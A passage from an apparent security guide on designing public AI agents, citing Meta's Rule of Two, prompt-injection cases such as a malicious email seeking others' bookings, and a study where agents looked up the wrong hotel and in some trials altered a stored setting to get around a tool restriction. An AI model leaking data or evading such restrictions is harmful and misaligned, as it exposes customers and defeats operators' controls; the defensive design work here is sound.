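*MATRA* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after assessing the risk that a malicious customer emails an agent to obtain other customers' booking records. The risk of the email manipulating the model stays high whatever the operator does, because the agent has to read customers' emails. In this assessment, the overall risk falls when the operator limits which addresses the agent can write to and removes links that could carry data out.

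### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that an operator can apply before writing any code. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, which means human approval or "another reliable means of validation". An agent open to anonymous users always takes untrusted input, so under the rule it may have access to private data or state-changing tools, but not both, unless it is supervised.

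The public travel assistant in Meta's example has the user's private information and reads the web. It asks for human confirmation before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit. In an anonymous session, an employee or the customer on file has to give that confirmation, because an attacker would confirm their own request.

The rule also seems to allow an anonymous agent that can read private data but change nothing. Tenable's travel agent leaked card details through a read-only tool, because its replies went to the person asking. It is safer to count a reply to a stranger as external communication. A public agent then has two of the three properties before it gets any tools, so it can't have access to private data without a reliable check.

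The Instagram recovery tool had all three properties, and the email check, which should have served as validation, failed. Meta published its rule less than six months before the attacks began. The company presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege (giving software only the access it needs) and warns that people may approve a request without reading it.

### Removing the choice from the tool

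A server-side check can still leave too much to the model. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in hotel software, where some users manage several hotels. If a tool accepts a hotel number, the server can check that the user has access to that hotel. But an attacker can steer the agent from the hotel the user is working on to another hotel the user manages, and the check will still pass.

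The model looked up the wrong hotel in 26 of 41 trials that gave it a plausible reason to do so, and the server returned the data every time. The researchers then removed the hotel number from the tool and had the server take it from the user's verified login, so a tool call could no longer specify another hotel. In 12 of 56 trials, however, the agent got around the restriction by changing the stored setting that determined which hotel applied. The agent must therefore be unable to change that setting, or the server must check a signature on it.

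Baig and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the model and may be the user, which makes their design more relevant to public agents than CaMeL. They also point out that passing any number of tests only limits how often a failure can occur, whereas a tool that doesn't accept a hotel number makes it impossible for the model to specify one in its request.

Developers can't assume that their tools come with such checks. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from Stripe, a payment company. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none has a mandatory check on whether the values in a particular call are allowed, such as the amount of a refund or the account that receives it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*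 (2026) also notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program between the model and the tools. It rejects unlisted tools, values outside an approved list, amounts above a ceiling, and payments without the key that prevents duplicates. It also rejects the call if an error occurs during the check. An early version accepted "not a number" as an amount because it rejected only amounts above the ceiling. The corrected version blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized attempts by a model that learned from each refusal.

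Checks like these are also fast. Comparing a number with a stored limit takes almost no time, while each AI guardrail check added roughly 1.5 to 2.2 seconds in a demonstration in *Securing AI agents* (Matsuzaki, 2026).

### Verified and unverified customers on two platforms

Salesforce's Agentforce treats verified and unverified customers differently, as in its order-lookup example. Salesforce also requires companies that supply add-on actions to label each one as public or private, and bars these actions from taking record IDs or field names from the user. This would rule out an update tool that lets a customer name the price field. Developers must also treat text from a model as untrusted, for instance by checking that a record ID has the right format before using it.

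In the standard setup that Ozil describes, the customer types the emailed code into the chat, so the code passes through the conversation. Operators can replace the standard verification steps with their own.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio relies mainly on user sign-in. A builder can turn authentication off, use Microsoft accounts, or connect another login service. With the last option, the builder can leave the agent open to everyone until the conversation reaches a topic that requires a login. This suits a public agent better than a single login rule for the whole conversation.

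Builders also choose whose credentials each tool uses. Microsoft recommends the builder's credentials for low-risk lookups such as the weather, and the user's for data that only the user may see. Users can sign in to tools when the agent runs on a company's own website but not when it runs in a mobile app, so an operator can't assume the same agent is equally safe in both. The setting that lets administrators forbid builders' credentials is off by default, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio.

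Many airline passengers have a booking but no account, so they can't log in. A code that verifies the customer may give access to more than they need, such as every trip they have taken. The operator has to build its own way to limit access to a single booking.

### An airline agent open to everyone

Suppose an airline's website has an agent that anyone can use without logging in. For each tool, the table lists the check and the harm that remains if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

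| Tool | Check | Where the check runs | What a fully fooled model could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search flights | Read-only access to public fares; a limit on searches | Search service | Misquote a fare in the chat; use up the search limit |
| Hold seats | Server sets the price and expiry; limits per session and per flight | Booking service | Hold the wrong flight, or hold seats up to the limits |
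| Start payment | Payment must match the hold and the price, and must be unused | Payment page and booking service | Send the customer to the payment page for the wrong hold |
| View a booking | Code sent to the address on file; short-lived token for that booking | Code page and booking service | Trigger unwanted codes up to a limit; misdescribe the booking to its owner |
| Change a contact address | Recent login; confirmation outside the chat; notice to the old address | Account service | Propose the wrong address |

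The hold tool accepts an offer number from the search and the number of passengers. It has no price parameter, so Tenable's zero-dollar trip is impossible. The limits on holds are the same as those described for held seats. The website displays each fare from the search service next to the chat, so users can notice if the model misquotes one.

The agent has no tool that issues tickets. It can only request a link to the airline's payment page, which shows the flight and price from the booking service. After the payment provider confirms the charge, the booking service checks it against the hold and issues the ticket. A forged payment record like the one Varda accepted would have no effect. The chat window makes a link clickable only if the airline's server created it, since a fooled model might otherwise direct a customer to a fake payment page.

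Viewing a booking takes five steps:

1. The customer types a booking reference into the chat. The server gives the same reply whether or not the booking exists.
2. If it does exist, the server emails an eight-digit code to the address on file and explains that the code will let someone view the booking.
3. The chat window opens a separate page on the airline's website, where the customer enters the code.
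4. If the code is right, the server attaches a token to the chat session. The token allows the session to read that one booking for ten minutes, and the model never sees it.
5. The agent calls the viewing tool, which has no parameter for a booking number. The booking service takes the number from the token.

The separate page keeps the code out of the model's input and the chat logs, and customers don't get used to giving codes to chatbots. Model Context Protocol (2025), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, similarly prohibits requests for passwords, access tokens or payment details through a form in the client program, and sends users to a separate web address instead. Vercel reports that the July 2026 version keeps this rule, though not every client program supports it.

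The code page must accept the code only from the browser that started the chat. Otherwise an attacker could request a code for someone else's booking and send that person a link to the page. When the victim entered the code, the attacker would gain access to the booking through the chat. An attacker can still phone the victim and ask for the code, so the email should warn customers never to share it.

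The code has eight digits because an attacker can spread guesses over many bookings. If the airline allows five guesses per booking, someone with 100,000 booking references gets 500,000 guesses. The chance that at least one guess is right is 39% with six-digit codes and 0.5% with eight-digit codes. The airline should also monitor the total number of wrong codes, because no single booking would look suspicious.

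Even after verification, the tool should return only what the customer needs. *Securing the Agent* (2026) assumes that a model may leak anything it receives, so it applies access rules before the data reaches the model. The airline can show the full itinerary in a panel next to the chat and give the model only the flight numbers and times. It can leave out passport numbers altogether, along with notes that someone else may have written.

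Read strictly, Meta's rule would also require the operator to switch off the hold tool while a booking is open, because the session now has private data. The operator could reasonably leave it on, though, because the tool has no text field that could carry data out, and passengers' names go on the payment page.

The booking token doesn't allow anyone to change the contact address, since every later code is sent there. To change it, the customer must have logged in within the past few minutes. The agent can fill in the new address, but the customer confirms it on the account page, where the model can't alter the text. The account service then sends the old address a notice with a link to cancel the change. It also keeps sending codes to the old address for the next day, because otherwise a thief could use the new address before the notice arrived.

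These safeguards are less convenient than an agent that does everything in the chat. Someone on the phone can't open a web page to enter the code and would have to use the keypad instead. If a travel agency made the booking, the email address on file may be the agency's, and some passengers will have lost access to their email. The airline has to refer these people to an employee, who needs a way to verify them that doesn't rely on what the chatbot wrote.
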